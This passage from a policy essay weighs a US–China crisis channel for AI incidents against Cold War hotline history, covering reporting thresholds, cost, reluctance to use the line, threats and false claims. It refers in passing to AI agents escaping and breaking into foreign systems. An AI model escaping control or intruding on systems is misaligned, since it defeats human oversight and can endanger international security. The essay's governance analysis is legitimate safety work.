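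Under Bessent's proposal, a government would report incidents that amount to national security events, and the government whose company caused the incident would presumably decide whether it qualified. The 1971 accidents agreement also left that judgment to the country responsible, a weakness that the secret codes of 1976 only partly fixed. The obvious AI equivalent of those codes would be a short list of incidents that always require a notice, such as an agent breaking into another country's systems, even if the sender considers them unimportant. Cold War experience offers little guidance on what else to list.

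### Cheap insurance or another silent line

The case for building the channel anyway rests largely on its low cost compared with that of a conflict. If it costs $10 million a year to staff, and a clash set off by a misread AI incident would cost $1 trillion, the channel pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such a clash by one in 100,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, but it is plausible. The hotline was also cheap, and one exchange like that of 10 June 1967 could have justified the expense.

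The weak point in this argument is that expense is the smallest of the channel's drawbacks. Sceptics quoted by Semafor think that an AI dialogue with China could backfire, and even supporters are wary of trusting Beijing. An alert reveals to the other side what went wrong and how much the sender can detect. Leaders who do not want rules for AI companies could also point to the channel as proof that they are managing the risk. A promise to report incidents, like the 1963 memorandum, requires very little of either side.

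Governments might also fail to use the line when they need it. After the false missile warning of 1979, Washington delayed its answer for weeks, partly because it feared giving Moscow a propaganda point. Officials would have more reasons to hesitate after an AI accident, because admitting one could embarrass a leading national company during a race with the country receiving the alert. This is the objection to the channel with the strongest historical support, since calls on the Chinese–American lines have also gone unanswered in real crises.

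A government could use the channel to threaten, as Kosygin did over Syria. It might demand that the other side shut down a company's models by a deadline or face a response. This would not clearly be a misuse, because the recipient may be better off knowing how seriously the sender takes the matter. But a threat would be most dangerous in the first hours, when neither side knows what the AI agent has done.

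False claims may be the most serious problem for AI crisis channels. Brezhnev made one about Afghanistan over the hotline in 1979. A false claim that an AI agent escaped would be more believable than his, because real agents have escaped. A spy agency could run an AI hacking operation, wait until the victim noticed, and then report it as an accident, listing only entry points the victim had already found. Each honest report of an escape makes this excuse slightly more plausible. If a lie is exposed, the next honest report becomes harder to believe.

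Frequent use might help with this. If the two governments exchanged dozens of small, accurate notices a year, each could judge a new notice against the other's record, and a government that lied would have more to lose. Simon and Simon make a similar argument about why leaders hesitated to lie on the hotline, but their evidence is thin, and nobody has tested the idea with AI incidents.

The two governments can test some of this before an emergency. The hotline's hourly tests mainly showed that the circuit worked, and an AI channel needs a more demanding test. At three in the morning, one side could send a report of an invented computer break-in, with realistic server addresses, and both could time how long the report took to reach someone who understood it and someone who could hold back a response.
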